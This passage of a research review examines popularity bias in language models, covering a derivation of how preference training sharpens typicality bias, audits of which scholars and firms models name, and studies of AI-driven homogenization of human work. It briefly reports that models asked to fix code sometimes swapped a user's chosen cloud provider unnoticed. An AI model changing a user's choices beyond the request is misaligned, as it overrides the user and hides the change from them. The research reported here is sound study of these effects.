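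Studies of similarity between longer replies also disagree. Fortier and colleagues found that a model's replies to the same request were already very similar after SFT and that later stages added little. But most of their average similarity scores were only above 0.7, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that replies with different ideas typically score that high too. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that different models' replies generally kept converging in meaning after SFT.

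Post-training can also make answers more varied. DeepSeek V3-0324 and V3.2 come from the same pretraining run, but V3.2 had further training with a new reinforcement learning method. In the census, V3-0324 gave the same answer in all eight runs for 35 of 96 categories, while V3.2 did so for 7.

### How approval could sharpen a preference

Suppose raters slightly prefer familiar text when two replies are equally good. Zhang and colleagues show mathematically how training can turn this small preference into a large change in the model's answers.

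Let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the model gives reply *y* before preference training. The reward for the reply is

*R*(*y*) = *u*(*y*) + α log *p*(*y*),

where *u*(*y*) is the reply's real quality, α is the strength of the typicality bias and the logarithm is natural. Zhang and colleagues also include a noise term, but it is the same for every reply to a request and cancels out.

Training looks for new probabilities *q*(*y*) that maximise

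Σ*q*(*y*)*R*(*y*) − β Σ*q*(*y*) log[*q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*)].

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence between the new model and the old one, and β sets how heavily training penalises moving away from the old model. Developers include this penalty because a model trained only to maximise reward could end up producing strange text that happens to score well.

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one reply to another can't improve the total. This means that *R*(*y*) − β log[*q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*)] must be the same for every reply. Rearranging gives

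*q*(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*) exp(*R*(*y*)/β),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Inserting the formula for the reward turns this into

*q*(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*)^(1 + α/β) exp(*u*(*y*)/β).

If all the replies are equally good, the last factor is the same for each and drops out. The new probabilities are then the old ones raised to the power γ = 1 + α/β and rescaled to add up to one. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature, with a γ of 2 equivalent to a temperature of 0.5.

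The table applies the formula to an imaginary model that knows four trees, with β set to 0.1.

| Tree | Before training | α = 0.1 (γ = 2) | α = 0.5 (γ = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | 40% | 53% | 84% |
| Maple | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| Pine | 20% | 13% | 1% |
| Hornbeam | 10% | 3% | 0.02% |

Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, an α of 0.1 means raters would choose oak over hornbeam only 53.5% of the time, but the ratio of oak to hornbeam in the language model's answers would rise from 4:1 to 16:1. With an α of 0.5, raters would choose oak two thirds of the time, and the ratio would reach 4,096:1.

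Sharpening never changes the order of equally good answers. It can make a model's existing favourite dominate, but it can't explain why the model answers "carrot" rather than "potato" unless "carrot" was already more likely. Parikh's result for base models suggests that they often have the right favourite before post-training.

The formula also shows that training can amplify preferences other than familiarity. With β at 0.1, a difference of 0.1 in *u* multiplies the ratio between two answers by 2.7. If raters found *serendipity* a slightly more charming word than *apple*, training could make *serendipity* dominant even though it is rarer. But the formula describes the best possible solution, and real training may stop well short of it.

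### Whether raters and models prefer familiar text

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness scores and checked whether raters found the more predictable reply more helpful. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which base model they used to measure predictability. In four other datasets, one of them judged by GPT-4 rather than people, the preferred reply was the more predictable one in 54% to 62% of pairs.

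This is good evidence that preference data favours predictable text, but equally correct replies can still differ in quality. A clear, well-organised reply may be both more predictable and more helpful. The comparison is also between whole replies, so it doesn't show that raters prefer Mozart to Farrenc as an example.

The estimate of 0.57 can't go straight into the formula either, because Zhang and colleagues measured the average log probability per token, while the derivation uses the log probability of the whole reply. For a reply of 100 tokens, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average equals 0.0057 on the total. The two measures are the same only for a reply of one token, and raters may have a weaker or stronger preference about single words than about paragraphs.

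Reward models could add errors of their own. Jiang and colleagues collected ratings from 25 people for each of 750 replies to open-ended requests. They compared the average ratings with scores from six leading reward models, scores from language models used as judges, and the probabilities that other language models assigned to the replies. All three matched people's ratings less well when the replies were of similar quality or when raters disagreed. Jiang and colleagues argue that reward models score equally good replies differently, which leads training to favour one of them.

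The match is weaker partly because correlations tend to shrink when the items being compared are similar. The result also doesn't show which replies the reward models overrate. If the errors were random, they might favour obscure answers as often as famous ones. But even then they could narrow a model's answers, because training amplifies any consistent difference in reward.

If preference training teaches models to prefer familiar text, they might also prefer it when they act as judges. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this with checkpoints of two 7B models, OLMo 2 and Zephyr. Each checkpoint wrote short stories and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other model. The stories became more predictable with training. Their surprisal per token, measured with an outside model, fell by 7% to 9% for OLMo 2 and 24% to 25% for Zephyr, almost all of it at SFT.

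When judges were asked which of two stories was better, training raised no judge's estimated preference for the more predictable one by as much as one percentage point. The data can't rule out increases of up to 2.7 points on an average pair, or about 5 on the pairs that differed most. The wording of the question mattered a great deal. All the judges could reliably tell a story from a scrambled version of it when asked which was better, but when asked which was more creative, Zephyr's SFT checkpoint chose the scrambled version 87% of the time.

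These results suggest that a model can start to write more predictably without developing a noticeable preference for predictable text. They don't contradict the evidence that raters prefer such text, because training directly changes how a model writes but may not change how it judges other texts. Two small models and ten story prompts are also a narrow basis for a general conclusion. And since each pair contained stories from different training stages, Nik Khah and Bahreini couldn't separate a preference for predictability from a preference for stories by more or less trained models.

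### Is popularity bias a kind of sycophancy?

Preference training may strengthen both popularity bias and sycophancy, but on current evidence popularity bias is not a kind of sycophancy. A shared cause is plausible because raters tend to favour familiar text and agreement with the user, and training can amplify either preference. The results for poems and stated distributions also show that answers can narrow considerably during preference training.

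The timing fits the approval explanation less well. Base models already rank the usual answers first in most categories, before anyone has rated a reply. In the census, the largest change came during SFT, and preference training changed little. In OLMo 3.1 32B, *serendipity* even fell from 14% to 7% and then 2% during preference training and reinforcement learning. If approval were the main cause, these later stages should have made such favourites more common.

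However, approval could affect SFT indirectly. Developers often use other chatbots' replies as training examples, and GPT models wrote some of OLMo's. If preference training had already narrowed those chatbots' answers, a new model would learn the narrow answers by imitation, and the change would appear at SFT. To measure this effect, researchers could train one copy of a base model on replies written by people and another on chatbots' replies to the same requests.

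None of the stage comparisons measured fame either. Parikh's scores measure how closely a checkpoint agrees with other models, and the other studies measured variety, predictability or error. To find out when popularity bias appears, researchers could ask each checkpoint to name composers, scientists and brands, and track the average log page views of the answers.

An experiment could directly test typicality bias, the supposed shared cause. Raters would compare two replies that are identical except for the example, such as Mozart in one and Farrenc in the other, for requests that both examples suit equally well. If they chose Mozart about half the time, typicality bias would be a poor explanation for why models choose famous examples, even if it affects writing style.

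If raters did favour Mozart, the next step would be to train two copies of the same SFT checkpoint, one on ordinary preference data and the other on data balanced so that the famous example wins only half the time. A third copy could be trained on data balanced in the same way for agreement with the user. If balancing for fame led to less famous examples but left sycophancy unchanged, and balancing for agreement reduced sycophancy but not the preference for famous examples, the two biases would be separate and a developer would have to correct each one. If either change reduced both biases, the case for a common cause would be much stronger.

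## Checking who and what is left out

A model that prefers famous names can underrepresent a group even if it has no information about who belongs to that group. Suppose a field has 100 qualified scholars, 30 of whom trained in the same region, and only one of those 30 is among the ten most cited. A model that always names the ten most cited gives the group 10% of its mentions. A group's exposure ratio is its share of mentions divided by its share of the pool, so a ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal. Here the ratio is 10% ÷ 30%, or 0.33, for the scholars from that region and 90% ÷ 70%, or 1.29, for the other 70.

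The gap shrinks if the model names less-cited scholars more often. If it gave half its mentions to the top ten and spread the other half evenly over the remaining 90, the group would get 21% of mentions, for a ratio of 0.70.

### Choosing the pool and counting the names

The pool should contain everyone who meets the request's criteria, so a request for early-career physicists needs a pool of early-career physicists. Narrowing the pool by fame can make the gap disappear. In this table, the model's answers never change, so the group always gets 10% of mentions.

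| Pool | Group's share of the pool | Exposure ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 scholars | 30% | 0.33 |
| The 40 most cited, if 6 are from the group | 15% | 0.67 |
| The ten most cited | 10% | 1.00 |

The last ratio is 1 because the pool uses the same filter as the model. Calculating it still helps to locate the cause of the gap. The group gets exactly its share within the top ten, so the whole gap comes from the bias towards highly cited scholars.

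The pool also has to include the people the model might name. *Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026), whose author works at Rankfor.AI, sent four models with web search 120 questions about estate agents, car dealers and insurance brokers in European cities. Each model answered each question five times, and about 26% of the 2,400 responses named an individual. Only 6.8% of the mentions of individuals matched a list of 939 professionals compiled from LinkedIn. Nobody named in the Polish responses was on the list, although 31% of those responses named someone. An audit that used this list as its pool would have concluded that the models never named Polish professionals.

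Name-matching errors can also affect some groups more than others. Żatuchin's program failed to recognise 33.5% of the Dutch names on the list, compared with 5.1% of the Polish names. Lower-case particles such as "van" caused most of the Dutch failures. The program also gave zero to a Baltic car seller named in 19 responses, because the seller's name began with a letter outside the basic Latin alphabet. A tester can catch such faults by running every name in the pool through the matching program before the audit.

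### How certain the ratio is

Running the example of the 100 scholars fifty times would produce 500 mentions, and the 95% margin of error would put the group's share between 7% and 13%. That range is too narrow if all fifty lists are identical, because they then contain only ten separate choices. Ten scholars drawn at random from the pool would include at most one from the group 14% of the time. The group's 10% share is therefore weak evidence that the model neglects the group in general, and the tester should also ask about other subfields.

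The design effect measures how much such repetition reduces the effective sample size. It equals 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of responses per question and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same question. In Żatuchin's data, *m* was 20 and ρ was 0.258, so the design effect was 5.9 and the 2,400 responses gave only about as much information as 407 independent ones. To get a margin of error for an exposure ratio, the tester can resample whole questions, as for concentration.

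### Which physicists models name

In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) asked six open models for physicists who had published in American Physical Society journals. They sent each request three times a day for a month and compared the answers with the society's records, which cover 468,090 authors since 1893. Scholars based in the United States make up 30% of that pool but received more than half of the recommendations in every task, an exposure ratio of at least 1.67.

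The models favoured highly cited and senior scholars. When asked for the five most influential physicists, they named people who were on average at the 91st percentile for citations. For the top 100, the average was the 84th percentile. These figures are weak evidence of bias, because influential physicists should have many citations. The request for early-career scientists is a better test. The people named in response were on average at the 66th percentile, even though early-career scientists have had less time to collect citations.

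That average is unreliable because many of the names didn't match any author in the records. For Llama 3 70B, the early-career recommendations averaged the 99.5th percentile, but only 10% of its names matched. Some of the others may have been real scientists who published elsewhere, but many were probably invented. An audit should report the share of unmatched names next to the ratio, since the people whose names did match may be the easiest to find.

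Relative to their shares of the pool, all six models recommended scholars with Asian names, the largest group, too rarely and scholars with White names too often. The mechanism in the worked example could explain part of this, if physicists with Asian names are less common among the most senior and most cited. Barolo and colleagues compare the answers with the whole pool, so we can't tell from their results whether this is the explanation or whether the models favor some names over others among equally cited scholars. Recalculating the ratios among scholars with similar citation counts and career lengths would help.

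It is easy to read too much into the gender balance of a short list. Four of the models named only men as the five most influential physicists. But in condensed matter physics, the largest subfield, 14% of authors are women, so five names drawn at random would all be men 47% of the time. Repeating the request for a month added almost no evidence, because three of the four models gave the same five names every time and the fourth nearly always did. Across all tasks, the models roughly reproduced the pool's balance of men and women.

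### Whether it matters who asks

In a follow-up with the same title, *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) tested 43 models in six disciplines. They used measures from the second paper in the series, by Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), which also tested remedies. The researchers asked the models in English, Spanish and German to name one, five or ten professors. They told the model that it was a doctoral student looking for an adviser or a director looking for staff, in Ecuador, Germany, Japan, Canada or South Africa.

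Location had by far the largest effect of these personal details. It explained 24% of the variation in the ethnic diversity of the lists and 31% of the variation in how many countries they covered, while language and role explained almost none. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* found that asking in the local language brought up local suppliers. The two results may be compatible, because Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues always stated the location, so the models did not have to infer it from the language.

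Prompts set in Japan produced the least varied lists and the most cited scholars. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that some of the high citation counts could be errors, because databases can merge researchers whose names look the same in the Latin alphabet. They also accept that local recommendations can be useful. A student in Tokyo who wants a nearby adviser should get mostly scholars who work in Japan. For that request, the comparison pool should be limited to those scholars, because a helpful list would look unfair if measured against scholars worldwide.

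Longer lists matched the pool's mix of groups more closely, but random lists would too. If a group makes up 30% of a large pool, its share of a one-name list is either 0% or 100%. Lists drawn at random from the pool would miss the 30% by an average of 42 percentage points with one name and 11 with ten. The tester should therefore compare the model's lists with random lists of the same length.

### Remembered co-authors

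People also look for scholars through their collaborators. *Remembering Unequally* tested whether models recall the co-authors of highly cited researchers better than those of less cited ones. It sampled 1,596 researchers from ten fields and eight world regions, half from the most cited quarter and half from the least cited quarter. DeepSeek R1 scored 0.70 for the highly cited researchers and 0.35 for the others. Mixtral 8x7B scored 0.63 and 0.35, and Llama 4 Scout scored 0.49 and 0.32.

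The matching rule compared only surnames and accepted any similarity above 0.6, so Hansen would count as a match for Larsen. Highly cited researchers tend to have more co-authors, which gives a wrong surname more chances to match one of them. With a threshold of 0.9, DeepSeek's scores fell to 0.33 and 0.10, so the original scores were inflated. The gap between the groups remained, however, and was larger in relative terms.

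The paper also reports more balanced results for some groups, such as researchers in clinical medicine and, for DeepSeek, in sub-Saharan Africa. But these exceptions depend on using Google Scholar as the reference. With OpenAlex, a larger database of publications, DeepSeek's gap was significant in every field and region. Some subgroup differences may also have missed significance because the samples were smaller.

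*Remembering Unequally* summarises an earlier study by the same researchers, which found no gender bias in co-author lists but too many Asian and White names. Barolo and colleagues found too few Asian names, but they asked for leading physicists, while the earlier study asked for the collaborators of particular computer scientists. Results about a group from one kind of request therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold for another.

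### A study that found no gap

*Who Gets Recommended?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and GLM-4 for 50 scholars in each of four areas of artificial intelligence. It found no significant difference in gender, race or country between the recommendations and its reference list of scholars. The share of scholars from developing countries was slightly higher in the recommendations.

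The choice of baseline explains much of the difference from Barolo and colleagues' results. Tian and colleagues compared the models' picks with 50 important scholars they had chosen in each area using citations and expert judgment. This is like using the ten most cited scholars as the pool in the worked example, where the ratio is 1 even though the group is largely missing. Their result suggests that models don't add much to the imbalance already present among eminent scholars, but it can't show whether focusing on eminent scholars leaves groups out.

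The study could also have missed a large difference. Suppose women make up 10 of the 50 scholars on the reference list and 5 of the 50 that a model names. The exposure ratio is 0.5, but the difference isn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.16). Combining the four areas helps less than it seems to, because machine learning and deep learning share many leading scholars.

The choice of models is a less likely explanation. Tian and colleagues tested commercial assistants, while Barolo and colleagues tested open models, some of them small. But Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues tested 43 models and found that the choice of model explained only 2% to 7% of the variation in four measures of diversity and balance. The difference in field, between physics and artificial intelligence, may matter more, but nobody has used both study designs on the same field.

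Tian and colleagues also report that the recommended papers had fewer citations on average than the important ones. This doesn't show that the models recommended rarely cited papers, because the researchers counted any paper with fewer than 100 citations as a false recommendation, and only 3% to 20% of recommendations passed their checks.

### Guessing gender and ethnicity from names

Barolo, Sánchez-Guzmán, Tian and their colleagues inferred gender and ethnicity or race from names, and the software for this makes more mistakes for some groups than for others. When Barolo and colleagues checked their software on 460 authors, it recognised 99% of the Asian names but only 63% to 69% of the White, Black and Latino names, and left the rest unlabelled.

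Such errors can cancel out if the tester keeps the names that the software can't label in the total. Suppose Asian names make up half of a pool and 20% of the answers, a true ratio of 0.40, and all the other names are White. Software that recognises 99% of the Asian names and 65% of the White ones would label 49.5% of the pool and 19.8% of the answers as Asian, and the ratio would still be 0.40. If the tester dropped the unlabelled names first, these shares would become 60% and 28%, and the ratio would rise to 0.46. Even when unlabelled names are kept, the errors cancel only if the software works equally well on famous and obscure names. One of the tools that Barolo and colleagues used was trained partly on Wikipedia, so it may recognise famous people more often.

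Labeling tools can also disagree. Tian and colleagues repeated their race labeling with two other methods and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One method scored between 0.56 and 0.68, and the other between 0.33 and 0.38. The gender tools agreed completely, but only after the researchers removed ambiguous names, which are the most likely to cause disagreement.

Even with more accurate software, a name doesn't show how a person identifies, and categories based on the US census fit a worldwide pool poorly. Publishing a spreadsheet that assigns an ethnicity to each named scholar could also cause harm, especially where the guess is wrong. It is better to use self-reported data if people have agreed to that use. Otherwise, the tester should publish only group totals and check a sample by hand. Many audits can avoid guessing ethnicity by using country of employment,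 career stage or citation band instead, which are on record and may be closer to the cause of the bias.

### Places and firms

Exposure ratios work for places and companies too, but the pool usually needs weights. In the airport study by Huang and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B answered only with Chicago's two airports when asked for one destination per call. The list has 300 airports, so these two have a combined exposure ratio of 150, and the other 298 have a ratio of zero. But nobody would expect O'Hare and a small regional airport to appear equally often. A tourist board that suspects bias should compare its city's share of recommendations with its share of visitors from the same departure point.

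A place can also lose mentions to a more prominent place with the same name. Żatuchin found that some answers about Dublin and Warsaw named businesses in Dublin, Ohio, and Warsaw, Indiana. Removing these cut the share of responses that named an Irish estate agent from 29.3% to 16.4%. A tester who only counted names would have overestimated how often Irish agents appear.

Żatuchin cites a study of 66 brands in twelve European languages, in which asking in a brand's own language instead of English increased recommendations much more for local brands than for global ones (by 0.80 compared with 0.15, in units that Żatuchin doesn't state). An audit in English could therefore make local brands seem more neglected than they are for local customers. This may not be true of individuals. In nine pairs of matched questions, models named a person in 37% of the English responses and 16% of the local-language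 ones, although this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.074).

Żatuchin also cites studies in which models never recommended about 99% of the businesses studied in and around Miami. Much of that is unavoidable, since a model that gives five names for each of ten questions can name at most 50 of 515 businesses.

Software providers are a clearer case, because market shares are available and the model's choice becomes part of the product. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Hand*, asked seven models to write Python programs for tasks such as speech recognition and cloud hosting. In code for cloud hosting, the models used Amazon in just over 30% of cases and Microsoft Azure in 2%.

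| Provider | Share of the cloud market | Share of generated code | Exposure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 32% | Just over 30% | About 0.95 |
| Microsoft Azure | 23% | 2% | 0.09 |

Fame does not explain this gap well, since Microsoft is as well known as Amazon. The models may reflect which services appear most often in public Python code. Azure may appear there less often than its market share suggests, because market share measures what customers spend, and large companies that pay for Azure may publish little of their code. The prompts also asked for "open-source services", which is an odd request for commercial cloud hosting, though it should affect Amazon as well.

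The choice of pool changes which company comes first. Google was the most common provider across all 30 kinds of task, but its services suited 28 of them, compared with 20 for Amazon and 18 for Microsoft. In the 15 kinds of task that all three companies supported, most of the models favoured Amazon, while Llama 3.1 405B and Google's own Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured Google.

When Zhang and colleagues gave models code and asked for a change such as fixing a bug, the models replaced a provider the user had already chosen in 2% of cases. Microsoft's services made up 11.5% of those replaced, the largest share of any company. This share alone doesn't show a bias against Microsoft, because it also depends on how much of the original code used Microsoft's services. The switches are still a concern for users, since 87% of participants in a small test didn't notice them.

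### Which standard is fair

An exposure ratio below 1 means that a group gets less attention than expected for its size. Whether that is unfair depends on the standard of fairness, and there are good arguments for equal exposure, exposure by merit, and usefulness to the person asking.

The best argument for equal exposure is that scholars who appear in recommendations are more likely to find collaborators, jobs and funding, which help them do work that earns further attention. If past visibility has shaped today's citation counts, using those counts to allocate future visibility rewards the same advantage twice. Equal exposure is also the natural choice when candidates are about equally good or when nobody can measure the difference. But equal exposure for groups doesn't guarantee it for individuals. A model that always named the same three scholars from the group of 30 and the same seven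 from the other 70 would have a ratio of 1 for both groups, although 90 scholars would never appear.

Merit is a better standard when the quality of the answer matters greatly. A journalist who asks for an expert on a new virus should get someone who understands it, and a company that builds a more reliable product has earned more recommendations. A merit standard can still share exposure among candidates. If two scholars deserve scores of 10 and 9, exposure in proportion to merit would be split 53 to 47, while always naming the first would split it 100 to 0. It is hard, though, to find a measure of merit that doesn't already depend on fame. Jinadu and colleagues distinguish a paper's content from signals of authority such as citations, venue and the authors' institutions. Content is harder to judge, but if an audit defines merit by citations, almost any lean towards famous scholars will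 pass.

The argument for judging answers by usefulness is that they are meant to help the person who asked. A doctoral student needs an adviser who works on the right topic and accepts students, and a retired Nobel laureate may do neither. This standard can favour obscure answers as well as famous ones. Its weakness is that it doesn't account for people outside the conversation. Many users could each get a useful recommendation for the same plumber while equally good plumbers nearby lost customers.

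Usefulness and equal exposure conflict less than they seem to, because many requests have several answers that would serve the user about equally well. Membership in that set should depend on the request, with merit counting only as far as it affects the user. The model can then vary its choice within the set with little loss to anyone. To test whether exposure is fair, people who know the field can mark which members of the pool would suit the request, without seeing citation counts or the model's answers. An exposure ratio well below 1 among those members is much stronger evidence of unfairness than the same ratio in the whole pool.

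## Judging whether people's choices and knowledge become more alike

Suppose that when asked to name a tree, one chatbot always answers oak, another always answers maple and a third always answers pine. If people pick a chatbot at random, two users get the same tree only one time in three. If all three chatbots always answered oak, any two users would get the same tree. Each chatbot is equally repetitive in both cases, so measuring each one's repetitiveness separately can't show how much variety a population sees.

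Variety within each chatbot's answers doesn't show how often different users get the same answer either. If each chatbot picked evenly among the three trees, a person who asked repeatedly would eventually see all of them, but two users who asked once would still match a third of the time. The match rate also depends on how many people use each chatbot. If each chatbot always named a different tree, and 80% of people used the oak chatbot and 10% used each of the others, two users would match 66% of the time.

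A tool can give each person more variety while reducing it across the population. Suppose 100 people each know five composers, with no overlap, so the group knows 500. If they all switch to a chatbot that gives everyone the same ten names, each person has twice as many composers to choose from, but the total across the group falls from 500 to ten.

### How often people follow the answers

Parikh's census shows that many models share a favourite answer, but people's choices become more alike only if people follow it. In a hypothetical market, the leading brand has 30% of customers and 70 small brands have 1% each, so two random customers use the same brand 9.7% of the time. Some customers then start buying the one brand a chatbot recommends to everyone, while the rest buy as before. The table shows how often two customers would now match.

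| The chatbot always recommends | 10% of customers follow it | 50% follow it |
|---|---|---|
| The market leader | 14.3% | 42.4% |
| One of the small brands | 9.0% | 27.9% |

When few customers follow the chatbot's recommendations, recommending the leading brand makes customers' choices more alike, but recommending the same small brand to everyone makes them slightly less alike, because it draws customers away from the leader. When half of customers follow the recommendations, their choices become much more alike whichever brand it recommends. A tester therefore needs to know how often people follow the chatbot's recommendations and what they would have chosen without them.

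### How varied models' claims are

What people learn is harder to measure than what they buy. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured the variety of factual claims that people could encounter in models' answers. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons, K-pop and the Falklands War. Each model answered them once from memory and once with retrieval, in which a program adds passages from web pages to the prompt.

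Llama 3.1 70B split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims. A smaller model then compared each claim with the six most similar ones and grouped claims that implied each other. This works better than grouping by embeddings, which can rate contradictory claims as similar. For example, the claim that Claude Shannon is the father of information theory has an embedding similarity of 0.94 with the claim that he is not.

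Wright and colleagues calculated the effective number of claims from entropy. A model with varied answers needs a larger sample to reveal its rare claims, so they compared samples with equal coverage instead of equal size. Coverage is the estimated probability that the model's next claim is already in the sample. If 1,000 claims gave 90% coverage for one model and 60% for another, they would shrink the first sample until its coverage was also 60%.

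Newer models generally produced more varied claims than older ones in three of the four model families, with Qwen as the exception. Gemma 3 and GPT-5 improved the most in a single generation. Parikh, however, found that GPT models' one-word answers had become more conventional. These findings are compatible because a model can include more unusual details in an essay and still give a conventional one-word answer, such as "oak".

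Answers from memory had an average effective number of 940, and retrieval raised this by about 657. It helped most on topics from countries for which the search results were varied, with a correlation of 0.73. Larger models did worse, with small models scoring 219 higher than medium-sized ones and large models 186 lower. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more, which may narrow what they write about a topic.

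The most varied model, GPT-5, had an average effective number of 2,621 claims per topic, while the top 40 pages of a Google search had 3,110. The search was therefore 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5, and GPT-5 was 15.7% less diverse than the search. The University of Copenhagen's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), reverses this comparison and says GPT-5's information is at least 18.7% less varied.

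### Whether a web search is the right baseline

A web search is a reasonable baseline because many people now ask a chatbot questions they would once have typed into a search engine. But few people read 40 pages on a topic. The comparison is between what a very diligent reader could find by searching and what someone could find by asking the model the same question in 200 ways.

Neither figure measures how much two ordinary users differ. Two people who search for "democracy" and open the top result read the same page, while two people who ask a chatbot in different words may get different claims. A closer comparison would simulate 1,000 people who each open one or two search results at realistic click rates, and another 1,000 who each read one chatbot answer. The tester would then calculate how many claims two people in the same group have in common.

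The study could also have overestimated or underestimated the gap. Wright and colleagues searched only for the name of each topic, so searchers who phrase their questions differently would find more pages. They couldn't always bring the search sample down to the same coverage as the models' samples, so they call 18.7% a lower bound. On the other hand, in an automated check, about 14% of the ungrouped claims should have been in a group. If web authors phrase the same claim in more ways than a single model does, this error would exaggerate the variety of the web. False claims also count towards diversity, so a more varied set of pages isn't necessarily more informative.

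### Experiments on writing and ideas

Experiments can show directly whether people's own work becomes more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Readers rated the stories in the five-idea group 8.1% more novel and 9.0% more useful than those written alone, with "useful" meaning suitable for the audience and for publication.

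The stories also became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group was about 90 without AI. It rose by 0.87 points with one AI idea and 0.72 with up to five. These increases are larger than they look, because unassisted stories' scores spanned only 8.1 points. The experiment had no later round without AI, so it can't show whether the effect lasts.

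*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) ran a modified version of the experiment with 97 writers, using AI ideas from a range of personas, and found no such increase. The assisted stories were slightly less alike than the unassisted ones, though this could be chance. The margins of error mostly rule out increases as large as the original ones. This suggests that the stories in the original experiment converged because the AI ideas were too similar, and that AI help doesn't have to cause convergence. The comparison again covers only stories written with AI ideas available.

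*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), a review of 19 studies, found that people who used AI produced more similar work. The average effect was small, at 0.334 standard deviations in the conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026). If similarity scores follow a normal distribution, a random piece of assisted work would score higher than a random unassisted piece about 59% of the time.

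The effect was stronger when people had to solve a defined problem than when the task was very open-ended. In one extreme case, only 6% of the toy ideas produced with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of those that people produced alone, according to the review *AI and jobs* (2025).

Work can also become more alike in style without becoming more alike in content. Nature Asia's *Writing tools make language more similar* (2026) describes research by Sourati and colleagues in which three older models rewrote thousands of texts. The rewriting reduced variation in the texts' complexity by 21% to 50% but mostly preserved their meaning. Since models did the rewriting, this test can't show whether people who use such tools start to write alike on their own.

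The instructions given to the model also affect how alike the writing becomes. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) studied 6,875 essays and found that AI help improved quality but made the essays' structure more alike. With a different prompt, the same model made their structure more varied. These results describe the AI-assisted essays, not the students' later unaided work.

### Whether the effect lasts without the tool

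The longest follow-up among these experiments lasted a month. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, gave 31 students ChatGPT for five days of creative tasks, while 30 others worked alone. The ChatGPT group produced better ideas during those five days but had lost its advantage by the next day, when everyone worked unaided.

The similarity lasted longer. On day 30, the average similarity between unaided ideas was 0.39 in the ChatGPT group and 0.33 in the other group, although the groups had started out almost equal. This is suggestive, but the day-30 test asked only for uses of a sponge. Each student's ideas also appear in many of the compared pairs, so a few students could have shifted the average.

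In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024) tested a much shorter delay. They asked 460 people for unusual uses of everyday objects over three rounds. One group had no help, a second saw seven ideas from GPT-4o in each round, and a third saw seven strategies based on an existing brainstorming checklist. Everyone then played a game for one minute and did a final round without help.

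Seeing the ideas didn't make the group's answers detectably more alike, perhaps because many people preferred to think of their own. But people who had seen the strategies kept producing more similar ideas in the final round. The experiment had no group that received the same checklist from a teacher or a book, so the cause may be the shared method rather than the AI. Dolan (2026) notes in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that de Rooij and Biskjaer's findings on persistence also rest on few studies.

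### What people look up and buy

Chatbot recommendations seem to influence what people look up. *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) combined volunteers' browsing records with their ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini conversations. For users who had shown no interest in a brand in the week before a chatbot recommended it, the study compared the seven days after the recommendation with similar periods two to four weeks before it.

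| Action | Earlier periods | After the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for the brand | 2.9% | 7.2% |
| Visited the brand's site | 3.1% | 5.5% |
| Visited its page at a retailer | 0.8% | 1.8% |

Interest in similar brands that the same answers didn't name rose by at most 0.6 percentage points, so a general urge to shop can't explain most of the change. But the study wasn't randomised, and some users may already have had the brand in mind. Iannelli and Ai work for Scrunch AI, which analyses how chatbots affect shoppers. They don't publish the number of users, and they couldn't observe purchases. The effect continued outside the chat, but they measured it for only a week.

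The study doesn't show whether shoppers became more alike. Only about 43 more people in every 1,000 (4.3%) searched for the recommended brand, well below the 10% who follow the chatbot in the imaginary market. The effect was no larger for less familiar brands, but Iannelli and Ai tracked only widely recognized brands, so they could hardly test obscure ones.

People may follow recommendations far more often if they let AI agents buy for them, because an agent that buys without asking gives them no chance to reject its choice. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites early evidence that such agents concentrate demand on a few products, and that a model update can shift market shares substantially.

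### When model text becomes training text

Models' answers can also affect later models, because people publish them and developers collect published text for training. Suppose a model answers "hornbeam" 1% of the time and the next model learns only from 100 of its answers. The chance that none of the 100 is "hornbeam" is 37%. If that happens and the next model copies the sample's frequencies exactly, neither it nor later models trained the same way will answer "hornbeam".

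Chance losses of this kind happen slowly when samples are large. If each model copies a sample of *n* answers, the probability that two answers differ falls by 1/*n* of its value per generation, on average. It would halve in 69 generations with samples of 100 answers, and in about 690,000 with samples of a million. Very rare items could still be lost, even with a million answers.

Variety can fall much faster if each model also exaggerates how common its predecessor's most frequent examples are. If every generation raised the ratio of oak to hornbeam to the power of 1.2, a ratio of 4:1 would become about 31:1 after five generations. Fresh human text in the training data would counteract both processes. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues that a variety of models also helps.

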